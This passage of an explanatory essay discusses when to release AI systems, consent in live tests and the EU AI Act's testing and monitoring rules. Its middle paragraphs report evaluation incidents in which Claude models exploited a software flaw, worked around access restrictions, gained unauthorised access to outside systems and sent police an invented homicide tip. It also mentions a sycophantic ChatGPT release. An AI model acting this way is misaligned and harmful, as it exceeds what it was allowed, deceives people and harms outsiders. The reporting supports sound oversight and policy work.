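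But nobody knows those numbers before a trial. AI Consult clearly improved clinicians' notes in Kenya, but its effect on patients' recovery remained uncertain. If the assistant averts 2% of the harm instead of 26%, it prevents 8 dangerous doses a month, and the fault does more harm than the assistant prevents.

An early release can also be hard to undo. Hospitals came to depend on the Epic sepsis model, and many of METR's programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Doctors who learned to ignore a bad first version may keep ignoring a better one. When a system has a very large user base, a bad version reaches many people even if the developer withdraws it quickly, as happened with the sycophantic version of ChatGPT.

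How early to release a system should depend mainly on whether someone would notice a failure in time to correct it. A clinician can fix a clumsy sentence from Hyperscribe before signing the note, so an early release risks little. If an assistant fails to flag a lethal dose, nobody has a reason to check again, which justifies a long silent run and close supervision. Where the benefit and the danger both seem large, the best compromise is to start early with very few users and have someone check every case.

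### Consent, and people outside the test

AMIE's patients signed a consent form, received $25 to $50 and could stop at any time. Most people affected by a live test don't get that choice. A patient may not know that the doctor is using a prescription assistant, and a pharmacist who has to check more changes didn't volunteer for a study. The Nigerian study kept the AI's advice out of patients' treatment, but most live tests can't do that. Asking everyone for consent can distort the results, because those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

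Even a benchmark can affect outsiders if the system can act on the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

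Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip through a police form while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

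The police received the tip on 18 July, and it went no further because the department's system flagged it as spam. The police still called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders, but Anthropic can no longer use these evaluations to observe how a model treats real websites.

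More serious incidents occurred in hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack only a simulated network, but the institute had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

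Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but missed the fourth because the set left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. A developer therefore needs to check the connection before a test starts, since neither the instructions nor a later search of the logs is a reliable safeguard.

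### The European Union's rules

Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows developers to test "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to choose job applicants, in real conditions before putting them on the market. The developer must first submit a plan to the national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. The developer must also register the test, which may last up to six months and be extended once for up to another six.

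The EU AI Act's *Article 61* (2024) requires test participants to give informed consent after a clear explanation of what the test is for and how it may inconvenience them. According to the text on activemind.legal, they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their data. Authorities can inspect a test without warning.

A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus extended Article 60 of the EU AI Act to AI in some regulated products. It also added Article 60a, which lets member states set up their own frameworks for testing AI in certain other products, such as vehicles.

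Article 72 of the Act requires providers to keep collecting and analysing data on how a high-risk system performs once it is on the market, a duty called post-market monitoring. The amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

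The consent rules protect people who take part in a test, but many of the people it may affect do not take part. If the rail operator tested its hiring tool under Article 60, it would need the applicants' consent, and someone who badly wants the job may not feel free to refuse. Passengers would have no say, even though hiring a poor controller could put them at risk.

The time limit also restricts what such a test can measure. Six months is enough to find out whether recruiters read only the top of the list, but even a year is too short to find out whether the people they hired are good at the job three years later. The operator would have to learn that by monitoring after launch, and would have no comparison unless it had filled some of the jobs without the tool.
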